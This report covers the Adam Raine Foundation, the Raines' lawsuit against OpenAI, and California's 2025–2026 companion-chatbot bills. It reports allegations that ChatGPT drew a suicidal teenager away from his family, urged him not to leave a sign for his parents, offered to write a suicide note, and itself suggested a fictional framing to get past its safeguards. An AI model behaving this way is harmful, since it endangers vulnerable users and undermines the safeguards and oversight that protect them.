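# The Adam Raine Foundation: founding, mission and campaign for chatbot safeguards

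## How the foundation began and what it says it does

The Adam Raine Foundation is an American nonprofit set up by Matthew and Maria Raine of Orange County, California, in the days after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The founders want to teach teenagers and parents about the risks of treating artificial intelligence as a friend or mentor, and to change how AI systems behave in that role. They also want to give money to lower-income families who have lost a teenager to suicide. The Raines have since campaigned for chatbot laws in California and in Congress, mostly in their own names, and there is much less public information about the foundation than about them.

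### Adam Raine's death and the ChatGPT conversations

Adam was the third of four children. In The Adam Raine Foundation's *Adam's Story*, his family describes a joyful, loyal boy who loved basketball, Muay Thai, Japanese anime and video games, and who often read a novel a week in his last year. They also describe a difficult stretch in his early teens, when his grades slipped and he complained of stomach pain. About six months before his death, he moved to online schooling. His grades soon improved, but the change isolated him, and his parents learned only after his death how severe his social anxiety had become.

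According to The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork around the time he left the classroom. It ran on the GPT-4o model. At the end of November 2024 he began telling the chatbot that he felt emotionally numb, and in January he signed up for a paid account.

His parents did not know about these exchanges. Matthew Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a Senate subcommittee that the couple got into Adam's phone about a week after he died, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, and found the chats instead. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

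### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

The Raines call ChatGPT an "AI companion" on the foundation's website, while OpenAI sells it as something broader. The difference matters to anyone drafting a law, because they have to decide which products it will cover.

A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI, sustains a personal, human-like relationship with its user. Character.AI's most popular feature lets people talk with bots based on real people, historical figures or fictional characters. In School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health*, Christopher Harris, who directs a school library system in New York State, describes how these characters email absent users to say they miss them. Companies sell general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, for many tasks, including homework and writing. Some users also confide in these assistants,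 and laws differ on whether they count as companion chatbots. People also use Character.AI for practical tasks, such as planning trips and practising for interviews.

A student who starts using a chatbot for homework can come to use it as a companion without anyone changing a setting. Students can type about algebra or loneliness into the same box at any hour and get a fluent, human-sounding reply. Chatbots also tend to reinforce a user's train of thought, according to School Library Journal. Teenagers may find it easier to raise a painful subject with software that does not judge them than with a parent or teacher, and many wrongly assume that the conversation is confidential.

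A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that an earlier version of the chatbot responded to language about suicide with a crisis line and otherwise did not engage. Experts then advised OpenAI that continued dialogue might offer better support, and users who treated the chatbot as a diary found the cut-off jarring. As a compromise, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to offer the crisis resources and keep talking. There is a reasonable case for that choice, but it means a product sold for general use will stay in a long conversation about a user's worst thoughts, which is much of what people want from a confidant.

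Adam's parents allege in their lawsuit that, over months and thousands of interactions, ChatGPT went from helping him with difficult schoolwork to being his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). PolitiFact found a similar shift in court documents about Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student who began with homework help and eventually exchanged "I love you" with the chatbot. Shamblin died by suicide at 23, and his family has also sued OpenAI. Both accounts come from families in litigation, and they illustrate how the shift can happen but don't show how common it is.

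Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, surveyed more than 1,000 American teenagers for a report it published in July 2025. According to School Library Journal, 72 percent had used AI as a companion at least once and 13 percent did so daily. When asked how they regarded or used it, 46 percent called it a tool or program, and 12 percent said they used it for emotional or mental health support. Trying an AI companion is therefore ordinary among teenagers. Relying on one for emotional support is much less common, but roughly one teenager in eight is still a great many people.

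Researchers have not settled whether the habit does harm. The New York Times cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. They reported largely positive effects, and some said they no longer had suicidal thoughts, but they had chosen the app and were judging its effect on themselves. The newspaper also cites a randomised study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. That association does not show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. This evidence makes the foundation's warning about emotional dependency plausible but does not establish it.

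### From funeral costs to chatbots

According to The New York Times, the Raines created the foundation in the days after Adam's death to help other families pay for funerals after a child's suicide. They changed its focus after reading his ChatGPT conversations. They got access to his phone about a week after he died, so helping with funerals was probably the foundation's only planned purpose for a few days or weeks.

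On the Adam Raine Foundation's home page, the founders write that they wanted to honour Adam by helping other families but "struggled to define our purpose" until they learned about his online life. They give more detail on the *About Us* page, where they describe their shock at learning that Adam had replaced nearly all human friendship and counsel with an AI companion, and write that the "primary mission came into focus" from there. No earlier version of the site has been found that would show how they first worded their aims.

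These accounts are broadly consistent. The original plan to help with funeral costs also seems to survive in the present mission statement, which lists financial help for bereaved families last, after the work on AI. The founders now describe that help in more general terms and reserve it for lower-income families who have lost a teenager. News coverage has largely stopped mentioning it. WSOC-TV's *'We found the chats'*, which covered the family after the Senate hearing, described the foundation's goal only as raising awareness of the dangers of teenagers' relationships with AI.

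The Raines started the foundation more than four months before they sued OpenAI, and apparently before they knew that Adam had confided in a chatbot, so it did not begin as part of the lawsuit.

### The three tasks and the activity on record

The first task is to educate teenagers and parents about AI as a friend or mentor. The documented activity for this task is the foundation's website, which describes Adam's life and explains why his parents worry about AI companions. A blog and press section collects coverage of the family, including a report on the Senate hearing and an article about the lawsuit. The Adam Raine Foundation (2026) promotes the Raines' interview on journalist Kara Swisher's podcast in a listing dated 8 May 2026. The accompanying text refers to Adam's death "this past April", which fits 2025 better, so the date may only be when someone posted the item. Visitors can also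 sign up for news of "Foundation Initiatives".

The foundation's website lists no pages for school talks, classroom materials or a parents' guide, and general web searches find no such programme in its name. For comparison, School Library Journal describes an AI curriculum from the School Library Systems Association of New York that sets out concepts for each grade from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school and is free to view online. The foundation may well have spoken to schools or parents' groups without publicising it, but it has published no comparable material for teachers.

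The home page also describes the foundation as "researching" the risks of AI friendship, but the site lists no study or report. The entries in its "Data Catalogue" have titles such as "Winter", "Ocean View" and "Suites", which look like leftovers from a website template.

The second task is to bring about "change in AI systems' ability to act as a friend/mentor", which can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, a chatbot should not act as a friend to a teenager at all, and a homework assistant should steer the conversation back to homework or towards a person. On the milder reading, it may go on listening if it has adequate safeguards, meaning design features or company procedures that prevent harm, such as ending a dangerous conversation or alerting a parent. The founders' call on the About Us page for "better education, safeguards, and understanding" fits the milder reading better,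 but their warnings about emotional dependency suggest the stricter one, because a chatbot could show a crisis line every time and still be the only one a lonely teenager confides in.

The Adam Raine Foundation says in a summary of its work that it advocates for safety standards and works "toward legislative change". The summary does not name a bill or any company that the foundation has approached. Much advocacy by Matthew and Maria Raine is on record, and the foundation's site has a category for congressional testimony, but the testimony is Matthew Raine's.

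The third task, financial support for lower-income families, has the least public evidence behind it. The foundation's website has a page for donations and a page thanking donors, but no page for grants. On the site, the foundation mentions "various services to families in need" without listing them, and does not give the sums on offer or the number of families it has helped. This is weak evidence that no help has been given, because a bereaved family may not want its name on a website and a charity can pay a funeral home's bill without announcing it. But a prospective donor cannot tell how much of a gift would go to families and how much to the work on AI.

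### Tax status, officers and income

The foundation calls itself "A 501C Organization" at the bottom of its pages. Section 501(c) of the US tax code covers more than two dozen kinds of tax-exempt organization, and the foundation does not specify there which kind it is. The type matters because the foundation asks for donations and wants new laws. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can usually take a tax deduction, but the charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) social-welfare group can make lobbying its main work, but its donors generally get no deduction.

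The home page gives no date of incorporation, list of officers, or figures for income or spending. It also gives no Employer Identification Number, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to track organisations, and a general web search does not turn one up. The founders' titles come from other sources, chiefly the Senate testimony, which names Matthew Raine as co-founder. The date in The New York Times, "in the days after Adam's death", is when the couple started the project, and the legal paperwork may have followed weeks or months later.

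The foundation may still have filed records. The IRS publishes a searchable list of exempt organisations, California's attorney general keeps a registry of charities, and an incorporation record would give the exact date of incorporation. Even a complete set of filings might reveal little about the foundation's finances, because the IRS lets an organisation with annual receipts of $50,000 or less file a short electronic notice instead of a full return with accounts.

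### Telling the foundation's acts from the parents' own

The same two people run the foundation, bring the lawsuit and lobby for bills, so reporters and readers easily treat the three as one. School Library Journal quotes a passage from the foundation's website and attributes it to "the family". The foundation similarly lists coverage of the lawsuit and the hearing in its own press section.

The safest way to tell the foundation's actions from the parents' own is by the capacity in which a person acts. Matthew and Maria Raine brought the lawsuit in their own names. The Senate testimony is less clear. Its title page lists Matthew Raine as "Father of Adam Raine and Co-Founder of the Adam Raine Foundation", but he never mentions the foundation in the text that follows, and he makes his one request of OpenAI on behalf of himself and his wife "as Adam's parents, and as people who care about the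 young people". The title page establishes that he co-founded the organisation, but it does not make his testimony the organisation's policy.

Other documents omit the foundation. Raine's written answers to senators' follow-up questions identify him as "Matthew Raine, Father". Fairplay's *Survivor Parents Skewer OpenAI CEO for Harassing Family of Dead Teen* (2025), a press release about a letter that other bereaved parents sent to Altman, refers to the couple as "Adam Raine's parents".

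## What the Raines tell the public and what OpenAI disputes

Matthew Raine set out the family's case most fully on 16 September 2025, when he spoke to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on behalf of himself and Maria Raine, Adam's mother. OpenAI filed its answer to their lawsuit ten weeks later. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret them.

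### The parents' argument and OpenAI's reply

In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) told the senators that he and his wife had believed ChatGPT was a study tool. By his account, it became Adam's confidant over several months, and then a "suicide coach". He said it was available at any hour, wrote like a person, and "engaged and dug deeper" when Adam mentioned anxieties that any teenager might have.

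In a filing of 25 November, OpenAI's lawyers replied that Adam had told ChatGPT about "recurring suicidal thoughts and ideations" going back several years before he first used it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). If so, Adam was already in crisis when he started using ChatGPT, and his parents' account leaves out how that crisis began.

Raine also said that the chatbot drew Adam away from his family and told him it knew him better than his own brother did. According to Raine, when Adam thought of leaving a sign that might lead a parent to stop him, the chatbot urged him not to. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Its lawyers added that, in his last weeks, Adam wrote of asking people around him for help and being ignored. The logs can confirm only that Adam wrote this, not what he said to anyone at home or whether anyone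 understood him.

The parents' most serious accusation is that ChatGPT validated Adam's despair. Raine acknowledged that it displayed hotline details, which he called "cursory", but said it always kept helping and eventually offered to write a suicide note. He told the senators that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Fortune (2025) reported 213 mentions by Adam, which matches that ratio.

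OpenAI replied that Adam got round its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character, and that he also found information about suicide on another AI platform and a website. It blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and pointed out that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

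OpenAI's defence that Adam evaded its safeguards is weakened by a New York Times feature, also run by the Oman Observer, which reported that he got the idea of a fictional pretext from ChatGPT. The chatbot had offered to provide information about suicide for "writing or world-building". The word "unforeseeable" is also hard for OpenAI to defend, because the company had already trained ChatGPT in how to respond to suicidal users. The evidence that Adam looked elsewhere helps OpenAI more, because it bears on whether he would have found the same information without ChatGPT.

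Finally, Raine addressed what OpenAI knew, saying that its systems flagged messages like Adam's for self-harm and that the company told neither parents nor the authorities. Fortune reported that the systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages. Software generates these flags by scoring each message, so the number doesn't establish that any employee read the messages. OpenAI did not address the flags in its public statement of 25 November.

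The Raines concluded from this that Adam's death was "avoidable" and that thousands of other teenagers could be in similar danger. Raine also accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch before a Google product. He ended by demanding that OpenAI either guarantee to families that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o at once. No company could honestly give that guarantee for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so in practice he was asking OpenAI to withdraw the model.

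### What the logs could settle

The competing counts are less contradictory than they seem. Some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide may come from the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence, because a message urging Adam to ring a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that the family's lawyers gave Adam's account data to The Washington Post, whose analysis found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's figure includes advice to talk to trusted people, which may explain why it is higher than the Post's.

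The timing of the referrals matters more than their number. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. It explained, as quoted in Information Age, that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" might give an answer that breaks its own rules. If most of the referrals came early, or came in replies that then continued with the subject, "more than 100" is a poor defence. A court with the full transcripts could quite easily establish whether they did.

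The public may eventually be able to check some of it too. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added on 17 December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to publish. The Raines' willingness to release more makes it less likely that they left out context because it would defeat their case.

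Even complete logs could not settle whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, because nobody can observe what he would have done without it. The family's causal claims have also varied in strength. When they sued, they said that he would still be here "but for ChatGPT" (Lubin, 2025, *A California teen died by suicide*). In the Senate, Matthew Raine called the death avoidable. In April 2026, Maria Raine went further and said that Adam would not have become suicidal without ChatGPT.

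Her claim is the most vulnerable to OpenAI's evidence. If Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, her claim is wrong as she worded it. But OpenAI's evidence for this is what Adam typed to ChatGPT while distressed, and medical records or testimony from people who knew him could support or undermine it. The Senate version doesn't depend on whether he had those earlier thoughts, because a teenager who has been suicidal for years can still survive if someone alerts his parents in time, and the Raines say nobody alerted them.

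OpenAI overreached in the other direction when it wrote that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, because a chat history can't show that either. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the Raines don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause.

### Whether other teenagers are at risk

Matthew Raine's claim about thousands of other teenagers needs different evidence. Most of the available evidence measures how many teenagers use chatbots and what they use them for. The Common Sense Media survey, in which 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, also found that more than half used one at least a few times a month, according to an NPR report on the hearing carried by The Public's Radio. That survey and another by Aura, a digital-safety company, both found that nearly one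 teenager in three used chatbots for social interaction or relationships, including role-played friendships and romances. Aura found that sexual or romantic role play was three times as common as homework help. These figures make it plausible that many teenagers confide in chatbots, but they don't show how many are harmed.

OpenAI has published an estimate that relates more directly to the danger the Raines describe. PolitiFact reported that the company estimated 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a figure of more than 900 million weekly users, which would mean at least 1.35 million people if the share had stayed the same.

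The estimate counts people in apparent distress, including adults. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have got help because of what the chatbot told them. The estimate also relies on software to pick out rare messages, so even a small error rate can change the total a lot. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, and follow both groups over time.

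In the Senate, Raine cited Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. This number has the same problem, because with so many users, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It is still a reason to care how ChatGPT responds, since it implies many chances to help.

A team led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a policy research organisation, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in a 2025 study that Fortune covered on the day the Raines filed their lawsuit. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped grade the questions by risk. All three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest, but their responses varied on less direct but still risky questions. Gemini was the most cautious and often declined to give even basic statistics.

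That result is better for the companies than the Raines' account would suggest, but the test used separate questions, whereas Adam's exchanges ran for months. McBain made a similar point, saying that conversations that start out benign "can evolve in various directions". Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who has also studied chatbots and suicidal thoughts, told The New York Times that they can be "an incredible resource for kids" but are "really stupid" at recognising when to refer someone to an expert. These comments and OpenAI's own admission about long exchanges make the danger the Raines describe credible, but nobody has yet measured how often it leads to a death.

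### Interviews and the changing message

The Raines first told their story widely on 26 August 2025, the day they sued. The New York Times described Matthew Raine hunched in his office for hours, reading conversations that also covered politics, philosophy, girls and family drama. The Independent ran Lubin's article with a photograph credited to The Adam Raine Foundation, one of the few signs of the foundation in the early coverage. The main message then was a warning to other parents, who might know as little as the Raines had.

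By the Senate hearing three weeks later, the couple were asking for regulation and blaming OpenAI's haste. NPR and local television stations spread that message, not always accurately. NPR wrote that, according to Raine's testimony, ChatGPT had not referred Adam to a crisis line. But in his written testimony, Raine mentions the hotline prompts and complains that the chatbot kept engaging anyway. OpenAI's count of referrals would rebut NPR's version but does little to weaken Raine's.

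In his written answers to senators after the hearing, Raine discussed secrecy and parental controls, and objected to companies using "fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children" (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). In October 2025 the family amended their lawsuit to make a more serious accusation, alleging that OpenAI had deliberately removed protections. They say the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI changed them, five days before it launched GPT-4o, so that the chatbot would stay in the conversation. A member of OpenAI's safety team has described the move away from cutting users off as a compromise made on expert advice, so the two sides agree that the policy changed but disagree about the motive.

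The couple continued to speak publicly in 2026, including on Kara Swisher's podcast. In their first interviews they had described a danger that parents had missed, but by then they were accusing OpenAI of choosing to create it. The newer message gives legislators more to act on, but it also includes more claims that OpenAI disputes.

### Changes to ChatGPT since the lawsuit

OpenAI began to announce changes almost at once. On 26 August 2025, alongside its admission about long conversations, it promised stronger safeguards and better access to local help. On 16 September, hours before the Senate hearing, Altman wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. A spokesperson told NPR that OpenAI was building a system to estimate whether a user is under 18 and to treat anyone of uncertain age as a teenager. Unlike age verification, this relies on behaviour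 and doesn't require documents.

Parental controls followed in late September. Parents who link their account to a child's can limit how the child uses ChatGPT and be notified if the system detects possible distress. Raine was unimpressed, and his answers to the senators cite a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, who reported breaking the controls "in minutes". The controls also depend on parents seeing a reason to set them up, and the Raines thought their son was using a study tool.

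OpenAI started rolling out age estimation in January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, about five months after Raine demanded its removal. In late February, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive alerts, and that it was testing its models on simulated long conversations about mental health. These tests address the weakness OpenAI had acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit.

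The evidence that the Raines brought about these changes varies from one change to the next. OpenAI made the first announcements on the day of the lawsuit and the next ones on the day of the hearing, so the family probably affected at least their timing. But OpenAI had already started some of the work, having told reporters covering the RAND study that it was developing tools to detect distress. It also faced pressure from other bereaved families and from legislators. The evidence linking the family to GPT-4o's retirement is even weaker, because OpenAI had newer models to offer and said that few people still chose the old one. In its two statements on the litigation, OpenAI does not credit the family with any product change.

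A later case also gives some reason to doubt that the changes have solved the problem. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, in April 2026, after all these changes had begun. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court accepts their account, the case will be evidence that the newer safeguards could still fail in much the same way.

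### Where the lawsuit stands

*Raine v. OpenAI* was the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company, according to Edelson PC (2026), the Raines' law firm. The couple claim wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. The firm also represented them in the Senate testimony, so their legal and public campaigns have shared advisers from early on.

In November 2025, seven other sets of plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate their lawsuits with the Raines', so that one judge would manage cases filed in different counties. They argued that the cases involved the same product and would meet the same defences, and that separate judges might give inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted it on 3 February 2026 (*Order Re*, 2026). By then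 there were twelve cases, and he paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. Raine may have feared delay, since his lawsuit was more than two months older than those of the plaintiffs who asked for coordination.

In July, lawyers for the plaintiffs told the court that the group of about two dozen cases could grow to 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the litigation, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December, Focal News counted 33 coordinated cases.

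A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out strict liability and leave claims such as negligence. The families answer that OpenAI made design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, that are defects like any other. Senator Richard Blumenthal took the same view at the September 2025 hearing, when he compared chatbots to cars with defective brakes. Even if the families win this point, each will still have to prove that a defect caused the harm in their own case.

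States have now made similar accusations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents. A state can sue over misleading marketing without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing the Raines have to prove.

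## The California bills the Raines supported

Matthew and Maria Raine supported two California bills to regulate companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, AB 1064, in October 2025 and signed the second, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. The couple campaigned as Adam's parents, and neither the legislators who introduced the bills nor Common Sense Media mentioned the foundation when they announced the family's support.

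### AB 1064 and the 2025 veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. Its sponsor was Common Sense Media. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and organises support. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it on 11 September 2025.

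The final version would have stopped companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain conduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of the later bill, lists some of that conduct: encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, disordered eating or illegal activity, and engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. A company could take sensible precautions and still fail this demanding test, because a language model can produce almost any text if a user steers it for long enough.

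On 6 October, the Raines wrote to Newsom: "We believe AB 1064 will help save young lives in our state." Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom* (2025) also quotes a separate letter in which 153 other bereaved parents, led by the group Parents RISE!, asked him to sign both AB 1064 and AB 56, a bill requiring warning labels on addictive social media sites. These parents linked their children's deaths to social media or AI, so 153 is not a count of deaths that families blame on chatbots.

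Newsom vetoed AB 1064 a week later. He wrote that he supported its aim but that its restrictions were so broad they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely, and promised to work on a new bill in 2026. Common Sense Media instead blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). OpenAI's lobbyists were among the bill's opponents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

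Newsom's worry had some basis, because California defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities: it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff analysis, says that ChatGPT and Gemini can fit this definition. A company that could not pass AB 1064's test might therefore have had to shut teenagers out of a homework tool. It might instead have built a safer version for them, which is presumably what the bill's supporters wanted.

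Hours before the veto, Newsom had signed a narrower bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

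Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after using Character.AI, was the parent most closely associated with SB 243. She spoke for the bill in Sacramento in April 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots*. The Raines do not appear to have taken a public position on SB 243. They first told their story only about two weeks before the Legislature passed both bills, and their October letter pressed for the stronger one.

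### The ballot proposal by OpenAI and Common Sense Media

After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI prepared rival California ballot measures. OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on what children could use, according to CalMatters (2026). On 9 January 2026 they merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have required companies to estimate or check users' ages, prevent manipulation through emotional dependency, give parents more control and stop advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, said he would prefer the Legislature to pass comparable rules (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026).

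Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's contents and the method. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter from two of them arguing that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could leave out emotional distress. Legislators would also have needed a two-thirds vote to change it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would have limited families' ability to sue. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then halted the effort.

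The proposal still influenced the law. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the 2026 bills were meant to build on its framework, and the bills share its approach to age, advertising and parental controls. But legislators held their own meetings after the veto, and they kept a right to sue in the bills. The Raines don't seem to have commented publicly on the proposal, even though the company they were suing was helping to write it.

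### Maria Raine's testimony and the 2026 bills

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026 as little more than a statement that the Legislature intended to act on chatbots and children's safety. He added the substantive provisions on 25 March, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote a parallel bill, AB 2023.

Maria Raine joined the three legislators at a news conference in Sacramento on 20 April. She said she was "mortified as a mother and as a therapist" that ChatGPT knew of Adam's plan and no one was notified (Wolffe, *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*). She then testified before the Senate's privacy committee and made her disputed claim about what made Adam suicidal. The committee approved SB 1119 7–0 that day, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13–0 the next day. AB 2023 passed its Assembly committee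 13–2 the same week (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, 2026).

AB 1064 required companies to keep minors out unless a chatbot was incapable of harm. These bills instead let minors in and required companies to take measures against particular outputs. Companies had to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, offering a diagnosis, engaging in sexual material, or discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. They also had to prevent chatbots from claiming to be conscious and from flattering children excessively.

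Most of the other provisions concerned parents and oversight. If a child had a linked account, the company would have to alert the parent to a substantial risk of harm. Companies would assess the risks to children every year and pay for an annual independent audit, with reports going to the state attorney general. The attorney general would set up a public system for complaints about chatbots, and each company would need its own channel for reporting incidents. The bills also included a private right of action, which would let harmed children or their parents sue for actual and punitive damages.

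### What a company must do about a suicide plan

Under SB 243, when a user tells a chatbot that he plans to kill himself, the company must follow its protocol and refer him to a crisis service, such as a hotline. It doesn't have to end the conversation or tell a parent, even if the user is 16 and his account is linked to a parent's. If OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is right, ChatGPT was already giving Adam the kind of message that SB 243 requires.

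The April version of SB 1119 would have added a duty to notify the parent within 12 hours of the account showing a substantial risk. That could be too slow for a child in immediate danger, but the danger did not have to be immediate, so a plan for the following month could also have triggered an alert.

The law as signed is weaker on this point (CalMatters, 2026). The company must still refer the boy to a crisis service. If it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat", it must also notify the parent of a linked account as soon as practicable, give the boy a way to connect directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or both. A company can therefore comply by offering him a direct connection without telling his parent. If it judges that his plan is not imminent, it doesn't have to do either.

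Several accounts of the law omit this choice. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, also listed parental notice among the bill's requirements.

One reason to offer an alternative to notification is that many children will not have linked accounts. Another is that some would be in danger if a parent found out, but the law already excuses a company from notifying a parent when that could seriously endanger the child, so this concern doesn't explain why notification is optional in other cases. Companies may do both, and OpenAI already offers alerts to linked parents. A company must notify a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously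 harmed himself because of the conversations, which leaves much of Maria Raine's complaint about the missing alarm unaddressed.

### Objections from industry and child advocates

In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition of business groups called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. Wolffe reports that opponents thought the bill could apply to adult users and defined harms too broadly.

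The Senate committee's staff addressed the effect on adults, saying that a company could either use existing methods to find out users' ages and protect only children, or apply the protections to everyone. The signed law keeps this choice, and companies that check ages will rely mainly on an age-bracket signal from a phone's operating system or app store. Adults should face the restrictions only if a company applies them to everyone or gets their age wrong.

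The complaint about harms is harder to dismiss. The law covers psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child", which excludes ordinary upset. But courts will have to decide what a reasonable child is, including whether that child is already lonely or depressed. The children most likely to rely on a chatbot may be more vulnerable than the child the standard describes.

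The Children's Advocacy Institute, part of the University of San Diego School of Law, opposed the bill in April because it considered the bill too weak. It argued that no law protects children adequately if companies may still manipulate them emotionally to keep them coming back. By July, the institute supported the bill on the condition that legislators strengthen it.

The signed law partly meets this objection. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming a special understanding of the child. Companies must also try to prevent it from encouraging a child to hide their use of it. These provisions do not appear in the committees' summaries of the earlier versions, and they closely match the Raines' account of how ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. The law has no general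 ban on emotional manipulation, however, so a company could use unlisted ways to keep children talking.

The list may also be challenged on free-speech grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that SB 243 was too imprecise to satisfy the First Amendment. The Senate committee's staff thought SB 1119's notices and advertising limits were narrow enough to survive a challenge, but did not analyse the barred outputs. A rule against excessive praise is probably more open to challenge than a required notice that the chatbot is AI, because it restricts the content of a conversation more directly.

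### The August amendments and Adam's Law

SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 in May and reached the full Assembly in August. The Raines made another public appeal late that month, which CBS News reported in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, with the quotation "There needs to be guardrails" in the headline.

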